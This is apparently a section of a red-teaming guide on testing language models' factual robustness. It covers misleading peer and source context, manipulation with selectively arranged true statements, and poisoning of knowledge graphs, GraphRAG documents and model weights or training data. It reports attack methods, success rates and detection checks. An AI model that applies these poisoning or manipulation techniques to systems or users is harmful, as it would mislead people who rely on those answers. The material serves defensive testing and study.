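Testers often ask another language model to spot contradictions, because a program can't easily compare free-text replies. Rajan and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 for this. When it was shown all the questions and answers about a path, it flagged 201 contradictions, of which 128 (63.7%) were false. On pairs of equivalent questions, 40.1% of its flags were false, though this task mostly requires checking whether two yes/no answers match, which a few lines of code can do.

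Newer judges also raise many false alarms. Orzechowski and colleagues had each of their seven models judge its own answers. The judges caught 40.3% of the wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of the correct ones, so 68.7% of the flags were false. This was still clearly better than flagging at random. But when the models revised the flagged answers, they fixed 40 wrong ones and spoiled 83 correct ones. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 caught about 98% or more of the faults that the researchers had planted, and flagged between 11% and 12% of the correct answers. A judge's score on planted faults can greatly overstate how many real errors it will catch.

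Results on documents are similar. In *Policy Central* (2026), eight judge models, including Claude Sonnet 5, working with a search program, found between 46% and 57% of the conflicts, redundancies and similarities between police policies. A new prompt raised the share of conflicts that Llama 3.3 70B recognised from 65% to 81%, but about half of its conflict flags were still false alarms.

Judges can raise false alarms in several ways. *Privacy Washing* (2026) reports that entailment models, which classify whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, flag too many pairs that are merely in tension. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a model reported someone else's false claim, and the judge treated it as the model's own. The same mistake could affect knowledge-graph tests, because a model may mention a common misconception in order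 to reject it. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) found that four models were 31 percentage points more likely to call a set of statements inconsistent if the statements depended on each other in a circle, even though such sets need not be contradictory.

Some apparent false alarms turn out to be real errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the false claim the researchers had planted. None was a false alarm, and 22 contained some other error. Published false-alarm rates may therefore be too high if the answer key covers fewer mistakes than the judge checks for.

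Judges do better when they have evidence to compare against. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported software flaws matched known ones, and it agreed with human experts on 48 of 50. A tester can approximate this by giving the judge the relevant triples and the exact rule, and asking only whether two quoted answers break that rule.

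Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases in which one judge had wrongly assessed answers to health questions. Three language models repeated its error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that even a judge that agrees closely with human raters can lead testers to find differences that don't exist, and recommends correcting its scores with a set of human labels.

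The simplest safeguard is for the red team to read every contradiction it intends to report. If there are too many, the team can check a random sample. If 40 out of 50 sampled flags are real, the share of all flags that are real is probably between 67% and 89%. The team should also check some answers that the judge passed, to estimate how many contradictions it missed.

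## Testing whether misleading context can change a correct answer

Once the tester has confirmed that a contradiction is real, the correct answers related to it are worth examining. In one case from Xu and colleagues, a model always answered correctly that a certain railway in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast, yet it denied that Belfast is in Waldo County. When the researchers added a passage placing Burnham Junction in the county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction. If contradictions usually had this effect, a tester could use them to predict which correct answers an adversary can overturn.

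### How the neighbour-consistency study worked

Xu and colleagues tested this idea on 2,000 facts, 500 each from natural science, arts and culture, social science, and sport. They chose only facts that do not change with time. For each one, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote three kinds of question about the correct answer:

- yes/no questions about an attribute, such as whether Belfast is in Waldo County
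- yes/no questions about a consequence, such as whether one event happened after another
- multiple-choice questions that ask the model to pick the correct entity from similar ones, using an attribute that the original question did not mention

Other model runs, one of them with web search, checked the wording and the answers. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three human experts approved it. Each fact had an average of 7.84 neighbour questions.

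The researchers also had a plausible wrong answer for each fact, which they promoted through misleading context. Some prompts contained messages from simulated peers, while others contained a passage attributed to a source, ranging from an anonymous forum post to a scientific journal. Some contexts endorsed the wrong answer outright, and others made only true statements about it. True statements could also change a correct answer. One model had correctly named Queen Emma as a co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii but switched to Queen Victoria after a peer mentioned that Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom.

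The main experiments covered four open-weight models: Qwen2.5 32B, OLMo 2 32B and two versions of Qwen3 30B, one of which reasons before it answers. In the earlier pilot on 995 questions, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 33.8%. The pilot used no neighbour questions, so it couldn't show which correct answers would change.

### The neighbour-consistency score

To rank the answers, Xu and colleagues gave each fact a score:

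S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

p* is the share of attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for its m neighbour questions. The researchers asked each target question 30 times and each neighbour question 10 times.

Suppose a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 50% and 20% of attempts. Then

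S = 1.0 × (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/4) = 0.09^(1/4) ≈ 0.55

The ordinary average of the four neighbours is 0.65. The score is lower because multiplication penalises a single weak neighbour more heavily.

If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, the whole score is zero, however well it does on the rest. This makes the score unreliable when there are only ten attempts, because a model that gets a neighbour right 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of missing it in all ten. A tester can keep one neighbour from making the whole score zero by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each neighbour's count. With this adjustment, the score in the example would be about 0.42 if the weakest neighbour fell from 20% to zero.

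Despite its name, the score measures whether the neighbour answers are correct, not whether they are consistent with the target. In the Belfast case, the wrong neighbour answer contradicts the target, but a model could get Marcelo Viana's birth year wrong without contradicting anything it says about his vice-presidency of the International Mathematical Union. Because the score checks correctness, the tester needs reference answers for every neighbour, so the score can't be used for obscure entities that no reference covers.

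### What happened under pressure

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues kept only the facts that a model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They ranked these by score and compared the top 35% ("well supported" in the table) with the bottom 35% ("poorly supported"). The table shows the percentage fall in accuracy after a single piece of misleading context.

| Model | Facts per group | Peers: well supported | Peers: poorly supported | Sources: well supported | Sources: poorly supported |
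|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 233 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 250 | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 161 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 215 | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The poorly supported answers fell further in all eight comparisons, but the size of the gap is less certain. If each of Qwen2.5's answers had either held every time or changed every time, the 95% interval for its 9.7-point gap under peer pressure would run from about 2 to 17. Narrower groups give erratic results because they contain only about 30 facts. For example, Qwen3's bottom 5% fell by 51.0% and its top 5% by 12.3%, but the Thinking version's bottom 5% fell by only 17.0%, less than its bottom 35% did.

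About one in six of Qwen2.5's well-supported answers still changed under peer pressure. As the number of misleading peers rose to ten, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on well-supported facts and from 76% to 60% on poorly supported ones. A tester can therefore use the score to rank answers by risk, but not to rule out that a given answer will change.

These figures exclude replies in which the model declined to answer. The Thinking version of Qwen3 declined more often on poorly supported facts, so the table understates how often it stopped giving a correct answer, although declining to answer does not mislead the user.

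The pilot result is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. When every simulated peer gave the wrong answer, Qwen3 still got 81% of the well-supported facts and 62% of the poorly supported ones right, far more than the 33.8% in the pilot. Both tests used the same model and answers it had given reliably. The choice of questions or the wording of the peers' messages may explain the difference. Either way, the 33.8% is the model's accuracy under one particular attack and should not be taken as a measure of its general vulnerability.

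### Whether the score is worth computing

Asking eight neighbour questions ten times each takes about 80 requests per fact, while trying an attack takes one. Trying the attack directly is therefore better for a tester who only wants to know whether a particular kind of context changes an answer. The score makes more sense if the tester has already asked the neighbour questions while looking for contradictions, or wants a warning about attacks that nobody has tried yet. It can also be computed with fewer requests, since Xu and colleagues found that the gap between the groups remained when they used only a fifth of the neighbours, or about two per fact.

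A mild attack may predict the result of a stronger one better than the score does. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) put 23 open-weight models under pressure from simulated peers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, four unanimous wrong peers overturned 14.7% of the correct answers that had survived a single wrong peer, but 73.4% of those that had not. This gap is much wider than any in the table, but the comparison favors the mild attack because both attacks were of the same kind and some of the overturned answers were probably lucky guesses. Xu and colleagues had mostly excluded such guesses by requiring 30 correct attempts.

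The model's confidence is another easily measured signal of which correct answers might change. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), correct answers in the least confident third changed most often, in 9.3% of cases.

### Popularity, difficulty and the choice of neighbours

The main doubt about the score is that it may only measure how well known a fact is. Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate each fact from 1 to 10 for popularity and difficulty. The median popularity was about 7 in the high-scoring group and about 4 in the low-scoring group, and the low-scoring facts were also rated harder. The researchers did not compare high- and low-scoring facts of equal popularity, so obscurity alone might explain the result. If so, a tester could pick obscure facts and skip the neighbour questions.

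The researchers' choice of neighbours makes this more likely. Every neighbour question is about the correct answer, so the score largely reflects how much the model has learned about that entity, and models generally learn more about famous ones. Xu and colleagues also tried giving some kinds of neighbour extra weight, which made little difference. If logical support protected an answer, one might expect questions about its consequences to matter more than questions about loose associations.

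A knowledge graph would allow a better test of whether inconsistency predicts manipulation. For each target fact, the tester could collect triples linked to it by a relation rule and an equal number that only share an entity with it. The tester could then check, among facts of similar popularity, whether failures on the rule-linked triples predict manipulation better than failures on the others. If they do, inconsistency itself is a warning sign, and if not, the inconsistency score mostly measures how familiar the model is with the facts.

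Model-written neighbours can cover facts that no graph contains, but most of the neighbours in this study are yes/no questions, so guessing and a habit of answering "yes" can both inflate the score. With equal numbers of the three kinds of question, and three options in each multiple-choice question, a model that guessed independently on every question would score about 0.44. Adding false controls, as OntoFact does, would reduce both problems.

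The type of answer also affects how often misleading context changes it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Hussain and Nielbo found that unanimous wrong answers from peers overturned 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers, 74.4% that were dates and 59.8% that named a person. A tester who mixes birth dates with birthplaces could mistake this difference for an effect of the neighbours, so comparing facts that share a relation is safer.

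### Attacking the links behind an answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether simulated peers could change a model's answer to a question that joins two links, like those in a knowledge graph. One example is "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located". They included a question only if the model could complete each link separately as well as the whole statement. Three simulated peers then asserted a wrong final answer (Rome), a wrong first link together with the answer it leads to (the basilica is in Italy, whose capital is Rome), or a wrong second link (the capital of Spain is Rome). The table shows how often each model adopted the peers' answer.

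| Model | Wrong final answer | Wrong first link | Wrong second link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 49% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 97% | 8% |

Both links supported every one of these answers, but the models still abandoned many of them. Backing the wrong answer with a false first link worked at least as well as asserting the wrong answer alone. The comparison between kinds of pressure is only exploratory, because the peers' messages also differed in length and, for some models, the ranking of these kinds changed with one peer or five.

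Ni and Zou also decoded each model's internal activity at the point where it began its second answer, to see which linking entity, such as a country, it still represented. In three of the four models, the original entity ranked among the top 100 words clearly more often than an unrelated one did, even when the model had adopted the wrong answer. Llama showed almost no such trace at first, but all four models did when the researchers hid the earlier answer from the conversation. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. The tester should ask about the individual links again in a fresh conversation before concluding that it has.

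Qwen3.5 4B adopted the peers' answer in 89% of cases when its own first answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. Any report of a manipulable answer should therefore state whether the earlier answer was visible to the model.

### Controls for the effect of context

Extra text in a prompt can by itself lower accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), false context cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.4% to 22.4%, but true context also lowered accuracy in every model tested. By contrast, in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), neutral context made no consistent difference across 26 models answering school statistics questions. The effect evidently depends on the material, so the tester should measure it by running each question with no context, with neutral text of similar length, and with the misleading text.

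Distraction may account for part of each fall. It is less of a concern for the gap that Xu and colleagues found, because high- and low-scoring facts received the same kinds of context. The new answers help to separate distraction from the effect of the misleading content. Hussain and Nielbo found that when models abandoned their SimpleQA answers, 87.9% of the new answers matched the peers' answer exactly, which distraction alone would not produce.

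A model's stated confidence is an unreliable sign that misleading context has changed its answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports that three identical assertions could overturn a correct answer about spatial or physical reasoning while the model's stated confidence barely moved. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, average confidence fell from 0.982 to 0.978 with peer input.

### Misleading a model with true statements

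Queen Victoria's appearance in a question about Hawaii looks like simple confusion. A careful adversary can also select and arrange true statements so that the reader draws a false conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied this with a method that first appeared in *Lying with Truths* (2026). (This is a different Hu from the author of the GPTKB papers.)

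The researchers took 1,090 false or unverified rumours from Twitter discussions of six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. GPT-4.1-mini selected factual material about each event and arranged it into a series of posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. The tested model first wrote an interpretation of the posts. They then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

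For example, some posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the start of the attack and later reported his death. The tested model concluded that he was the first victim. In knowledge-graph terms, it inferred a third triple from two true ones, which no relation rule allows.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest (42.4%), and the much older Claude 3 Haiku accepted the most (91.5%). A majority vote over five runs still accepted 60% to 75%, depending on the group of models, because all five runs had read the same posts. A separate judge model that could see both the posts and the five reports accepted 58% to 70%.

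This is strong evidence that models misjudge what a set of true statements supports. It is weaker evidence that their answers can be manipulated, because the researchers did not first select rumours that each model already identified as false. When they gave GPT-4.1-mini a smaller set of rumours without posts, it correctly judged only 22.7% of those with a known answer. Some of the unverified rumours may also have been true. A strict test of manipulation would apply the same method to facts that the model reliably gets right.

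A graph can be used to determine the correct answers for such a test. In a second experiment, Hu, He and colleagues built artificial worlds whose entities were linked by relations such as "happened before" and "is inside". A set of statements supports the claim that x happened before y only if a chain of stated links leads from x to y. If the posts say only that A came before B and D before C, they don't support "A came before C", even if the story suggests it. A program can check this from the stated links alone, without any other information about the events.

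The researchers tested in these worlds whether the model's reactions alone could expose a misleading story. They measured how far each post, on its own, shifted the model towards the claim, and how much these shifts varied. Stories that really supported their claims produced patterns much like those of the misleading ones. A cut-off set on short plain statements flagged 81% to 100% of the supporting stories, depending on the model. An influential statement may be good evidence, so the tester has to check what follows from it.

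Hu, He and colleagues also built a monitor that does a simple version of this check. A model labels each post as establishing the claim, only suggesting it, counting against it or being irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if enough posts favour the claim but none establishes it. It caught 91.1% of misleading feeds and wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary ones. Because it requires a single post to establish the claim, it will also flag many true claims that follow only from several posts together.

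The warning and a new option to answer "uncertain" together raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. These gains are less impressive than they sound, because the test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have been right 66.4% of the time. With the monitor, the models reached 68.3% to 76.8% when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones, and each scored lower with the real names.

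### Making answers harder to change

Xu and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step had mixed effects and sometimes made the results worse. Under peer pressure, for example, the fall for Qwen2.5's poorly supported answers grew from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking the model to reconsider after its first reply worked better, cutting the fall for Qwen3's poorly supported answers from 28.8% to 16.0%.

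They also developed a remedy called structure-aware training. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong and first taught it the answers by ordinary fine-tuning. They then made two copies of the model. The teacher copy stayed fixed and saw only the question x. The student copy saw the same question together with some context c, which was either a passage about neighbouring facts or unrelated web text. Training adjusted the student to minimise the average of

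D_KL(P_teacher(y | x) ‖ P_student(y | c, x))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when each possible answer y has the same probability under both copies. The student therefore learned to answer as if the context were not there.

After this training, the model got 93.0% of the new facts right without misleading context and 60.6% with it. With two ordinary fine-tuning methods, it got 30.9% and 33.4% right under misleading context. The improvement was large, but misleading context still changed about a third of the correct answers the model had learned. The experiment covered only 100 facts in one model, all newly taught, so it doesn't show whether the method would protect what a model already knew.

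The researchers also did not test whether the trained model would still accept a correction. A model that learns to ignore context may also ignore context that is right, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could entrench false information. Hussain and Nielbo measured this tradeoff for several prompts meant to make models resist wrong peers. With the strongest published prompt, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when the peers were right. Reasoning before answering improved both measures on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, but made no clear difference on subjects that depend mainly on recall, as most facts in a knowledge graph do.

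Applications that retrieve documents face the same trade-off because they need the model to use those documents. According to *When Context Misleads* (2026), some methods that help models resist false documents also make them less accurate when the documents are correct. A red team that recommends a remedy should therefore test whether the model still corrects a wrong answer when given correct context, as well as whether it keeps a right answer when given misleading context.

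Studies disagree about whether models are easier to mislead or to correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that peers misled four open-weight models more easily than they corrected them. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct answers, while correct peers fixed 59.6% of wrong ones. The balance probably depends on the models and the questions, so a tester can't assume either result will hold.

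### Evidence on current models

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the neighbour-consistency score has results only for open-weight models from the Qwen and OLMo families. In the closest test of recent commercial models, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word. Each model filled the blank 100 times on its own. It then chose between words, with and without a report that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

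All six models moved towards the group's choice. When the group's word was one that the model had sometimes used itself, that word's share of the model's choices rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. With ten, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models barely shifted when the group's word had a very different meaning from their favourite. These blanks have no single correct answer, so a shift isn't an error, and the study didn't directly test answers about facts. But the results suggest that testers should choose wrong answers close to the right one, since an implausible alternative could make a vulnerable model look robust.

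Larger models aren't reliably harder to mislead. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted a unanimous group's wrong answer in 7.1% of cases, compared with 27.8% for models with 4 billion or fewer. But Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity among models with 14 to 70 billion total parameters. In Xu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the gap between well-supported and poorly supported facts showed no clear trend with size.

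## Attacks that supply false facts and relations

In the experiments so far, the misleading text went into the prompt. An adversary could instead alter a knowledge graph that is used to answer many people's questions, and would only have to do the work once. Members of the public can edit Wikidata, and some applications build their graphs automatically from web pages that outsiders can change. Relation rules catch some kinds of false facts in a graph far better than others.

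### How a system answers from a graph

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, use the example question "Which country is the movie Manchester By The Sea filmed in?" A typical system answers it in four steps, following the division in Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*:

1. **Entity linking.** The program matches names in the question to entities in the graph, here the film.
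2. **Retrieval.** It collects triples around that entity, for example that the crew shot the film in a town called Manchester-by-the-Sea and that the town is in Massachusetts.
3. **Reasoning.** It follows the links to candidate answers, here from the film through the town and the state to the United States.
4. **Answer generation.** A language model receives the question with the retrieved material and writes the reply.

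Some systems leave the third step to the language model.

If no suitable graph exists, a program can build one from documents. Microsoft's GraphRAG does this, as Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. It cuts the documents into chunks, has a language model extract triples from each chunk, and merges the results. It then divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities and writes a summary of each. To answer a question, it retrieves the relevant summaries.

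An attacker can add a false link to an existing graph, change the documents used to build a graph automatically, or alter the question so that the program retrieves the wrong triples.

### Poisoning the graph or its documents

In the film example, one false link between Manchester and England makes the system answer "United Kingdom". Zhao and colleagues studied an attacker who can add a few triples but not delete any, and who uses only entities and relations already in the graph. The attacker doesn't know the right answer and can't see inside the system. In tests of four retrieval methods, the retrieved facts included at least one false triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions.

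Retrieving a false triple did not always lead to a wrong answer, because the language models sometimes ignored it. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also more sensitive to the poisoning. This may be because they make more use of the triples they retrieve, including false ones.

Poisoning the documents is harder, because the false claim must survive the conversion into a graph. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on ordinary document retrieval and on GraphRAG. An older attack, PoisonedRAG, produced the attacker's answer in 79.8% of cases with ordinary retrieval. With GraphRAG, it succeeded in 40.1% under local search, which looks for individual entities and links, and 10.7% under global search, which ranks whole communities.

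The researchers' own attack, KEPo, presents the false answer as a later development of a true fact. It succeeded in 72.2% of cases under local search and 31.7% under global search. Excluding questions that the system already got wrong before the attack, the rates were 63.1% and 27.1%. Three standard defences barely helped. On a set of questions about stories, the best of them reduced the success rate from 41.6% to 41.0%.

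KEPo also shows a limit of the single-value rule. Companies change their chief executives, so a false report of a new appointment doesn't contradict the true record of the old one. The tester has to check where the report came from.

Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who can only change words in existing documents. They used *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles on financial crises, and wrote 20 to 30 questions per text. Targeted edits produced the attacker's answer in about 91% of cases on average. The average number of words changed was between 155 and 334, depending on the text, though 48 were enough in one case.

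A second attack, not aimed at any particular answer, made references to people and things slightly vaguer, so that the program treated two mentions of the same entity as separate entities. Changing 60 words out of 134,072 cut accuracy from 95% to 50%. With so few questions, that is roughly 9 to 14 fewer correct answers. Swapping in synonyms without regard to these references cut accuracy only to 85%, so the choice of words evidently mattered.

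Only 28% of the links in the original graph survived that attack. Some of the lost links would probably have disappeared anyway, because a language model seldom extracts exactly the same triples twice. Splitting an entity also prevents the single-value rule from detecting contradictions, as with the five entries for the river Elbe.

### Altered questions and deleted links

An attacker may not need to change the graph. Kumar and Mishra had a model reword questions without altering the right answers, for example by reversing the order in which a question mentions its links. On ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions, the accuracy of one graph-based system fell from 52.9% to 0.68%, even though 74% of the retrieved graphs contained the right answer.

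To find which stage was failing, the researchers gave the system the reworded questions with the triples it had retrieved for the original ones. Accuracy returned to 52.76%, which suggests that retrieval was failing rather than reasoning. A system with a different retrieval method kept most of its accuracy on the same questions.

However, the size of the fall is hard to explain. Accuracy fell to 20.3% when the researchers only replaced the words for a relation with synonyms, although they report that the retrieved graphs kept the same structure. With the original retrieved graphs, the same synonyms did almost no harm. Something other than the wording may have lowered the scores, such as the way the program prepared the new graphs. A tester who gets a result like this should rerun the original questions through exactly the same steps.

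Rewording questions is also less useful to an attacker than poisoning, because it makes the system fail but doesn't let the attacker choose the false answer. Rewording matters most if an attacker controls a program that rewrites other people's questions.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-LTM*, measured how much more damage an attacker can do with each further level of access. With Llama 3 8B, the average answer score across three sets of questions was 30.8 before any attack. An attacker who saw only how the system ranked its passages could reduce it to 19.8 by swapping words in the question. An attacker with access to the retriever's internal calculations could reduce it to 14.7. Also deleting triples that linked separate passages lowered it only slightly more, to 13.9. Deleting a triple creates no contradiction for a relation rule to detect.

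### What outside checks catch

In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program outside the language model can catch missing and false facts in retrieved material. They used five question sets, including CLUTRR, which uses made-up family stories, and the human-written WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions.

Their system first selects a compact context, a short list of facts from which an answer follows. These lists averaged 14.7 facts on WebQSP. Given these lists, seven open models gave exactly the right set of answers to 54.1% of the questions, compared with 43.9% when given the 100 facts that an existing retriever chose. The system then tests whether an answer follows from the listed facts (the derivability check) and whether any of them conflict (the consistency check).

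The derivability check doesn't reliably detect missing facts. After the researchers removed needed facts from WebQSP contexts, it passed 419 of 1,438. Comparing each context with the whole graph reduced this to zero, but that works only if the whole graph still has the missing facts. A pass also doesn't guarantee a right answer. On test questions, the answer that followed from the facts was right in 78.7% of passing cases on WebQSP and 52.0% on ComplexWebQuestions. When the researchers also required exactly one possible answer, these figures rose to about 90% and 96% on questions set aside for a final test, but only 17.6% and 4.9% of those questions qualified.

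The consistency check needs a second path between the same two people to detect a false fact. Suppose the context says that Clara is David's sister, and an attacker adds that David is Clara's father. The rules of kinship show that these two facts conflict. With hand-written kinship rules, the check caught at least 99.8% of such contradictions in compact contexts from the family stories.

Most graphs have no such rules, so the researchers also built a check that learns from the graph itself. A program walks the graph at random and counts which relation the graph stores between the two ends of each path. The score of a claimed relation p, given another path π between the same entities, is

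P(p | π, some relation is stored) = P(p | π) / (1 − P(none | π))

Suppose that in 1,000 walks along a "sister" link, the graph stores no direct relation between the two ends in 400 cases, "sibling" in 597 and "father" in 3. The score for "father" is its share of the 600 walks with a direct relation, 3/600 or 0.5%, which is suspiciously low. The check also flags a second value for any relation that has only one value for at least 99% of its subjects.

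The learned check caught 83% to 100% of the contradictions that the researchers added to compact contexts. Its results on WebQSP depended heavily on when the false fact entered:

| When the false fact entered | Kind of false fact | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| After retrieval | Reversed relation between two named entities | 96.8% |
| After retrieval | Reversed relation through an unnamed record, such as a marriage | 83.0% |
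| After retrieval | Second value for a single-value relation | 96.4% |
| Before retrieval | Second value for a single-value relation | 63.9% |
| Before retrieval | Wrong object in place of the right one | 0.2% |

The rates for reversed relations are high because the researchers added each false fact to a pair of entities that a true fact already joined, so a second path always existed. In ordinary compact contexts from WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, only 451 of 17,881 mentions of facts between named entities (2.5%) had a second path. The single-value rule could judge another 2.2%, and the check had no evidence either way for the remaining 95%.

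The most worrying attack replaces the correct object of a fact with a wrong one. The check caught 2 of 1,132 such cases, or 14 counting contexts from which no answer followed. The retriever follows the false link and collects facts along the way, so facts that would contradict it seldom reach the context. On WebQSP, 43.1% of the questions with such a replacement ended in a wrong answer that neither check had caught. A false value added alongside the true one is much easier to catch because the true value is still present.

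The check still misses false relations when more facts are retrieved. At least one fact had a second path in 92.7% of the 100-fact WebQSP contexts. But when the researchers added a reversed relation to 165 of these contexts, the check flagged only 1.2%, the same share as without the false fact. Larger contexts contain more unusual but true combinations, which make a false one harder to detect.

The check's low false-alarm rate is also misleading. Jwa and colleagues set it to flag 1% of consistent contexts, but most of these have no second path, so the check never flags them. It flagged 27% of the consistent contexts that do have one. Ontology checkers had a similar problem, flagging correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

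The researchers then looked for errors already in the graphs. Language models compared the facts with Wikidata and confirmed 18 errors, which appeared 32 times in the compact contexts. Only two of these appearances had a second path. The check flagged both, but it also flagged 124 other mentions, none of them confirmed as errors. In denser contexts built around particular facts, it flagged nearly all the true facts as well as the false ones. When GPT-5 judged the facts again, it found 41 errors instead of 18, but the check still did no better than chance at telling true facts from false ones.

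These results concern facts that a system retrieves for one question. A tester who can read the whole graph has more facts to compare and should check each new triple against the rest of the graph, preferably using an older copy to see what changed. This check is most useful against an attacker like the one Zhao and colleagues describe, who can add facts but not remove the true ones.

### Facts planted in a model

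An attacker can also plant a false fact in the model itself by editing its weights or poisoning its training data. Suppose an edit changes Anna's husband from Boris to David. If the model answers that Anna's husband is David but still names Anna as Boris's wife, a tester can detect the edit because the two answers conflict. If the model's answers about David, Boris and their children also change to match, a tester cannot detect the edit by checking relation rules.

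Early editing methods often left such traces. Roi Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits test set for *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) to check whether related facts change along with an edited one. The leading methods of the time often failed to update the related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. This fits the argument by Chang and colleagues that a small update to the weights need not spread to a fact's consequences. Later researchers have tried to fix this problem. *ChainEdit* (2025), for example, uses logical rules to spread an edit to the facts that follow from it. This is meant to make legitimate corrections work properly, but it would also make a malicious edit harder to find.

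An inconsistency is only weak evidence of tampering, because the reversal curse can produce similar mismatches in untouched models. If an earlier version of the model is available, the tester can ask both versions the same questions. A fact deserves a closer look if its direct answer has changed but the answers about neighbouring facts have not.

General tests are unlikely to reveal planted facts. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert false biomedical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts.

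How far a planted fact spreads depends on how the attacker plants it. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false fact as true. According to *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared this method with others in 2025 and found that it was the only one whose false facts carried over to related questions, held up when challenged, and looked like real knowledge in the model's internal activity.

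Sutradhar and Roger wanted to make a model act on false facts without training a new model for each one. The method was meant for safety research, for example to make a model act as if nobody were testing it. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a special tag before its document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

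The model also used the planted facts when answering questions about their implications. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers tested such facts indirectly, for example by asking how high above sea level Canada's capital is. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model used most kinds of false fact nearly as often as models trained separately on each one. Answers to neighbour questions, like those behind the neighbour-consistency score, would therefore often support the planted fact if the tester checked only that the answers agreed.

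Two other results might help a tester. When a user told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, the model gave up its false facts more often than the separately trained models did. Models also abandon true facts under pressure, so giving up a fact doesn't prove it was planted, and the tester should challenge some true facts of similar difficulty for comparison. The separately trained models became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite, which shows that a planted fact can leave traces far from its neighbours. These experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

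If a planted fact has spread, the tester needs an outside source of truth. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into training text and screened the resulting model's output against relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8% and left scores on standard benchmarks unchanged. The review also reports that the graph screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output and that about four in five of its flags were correct.

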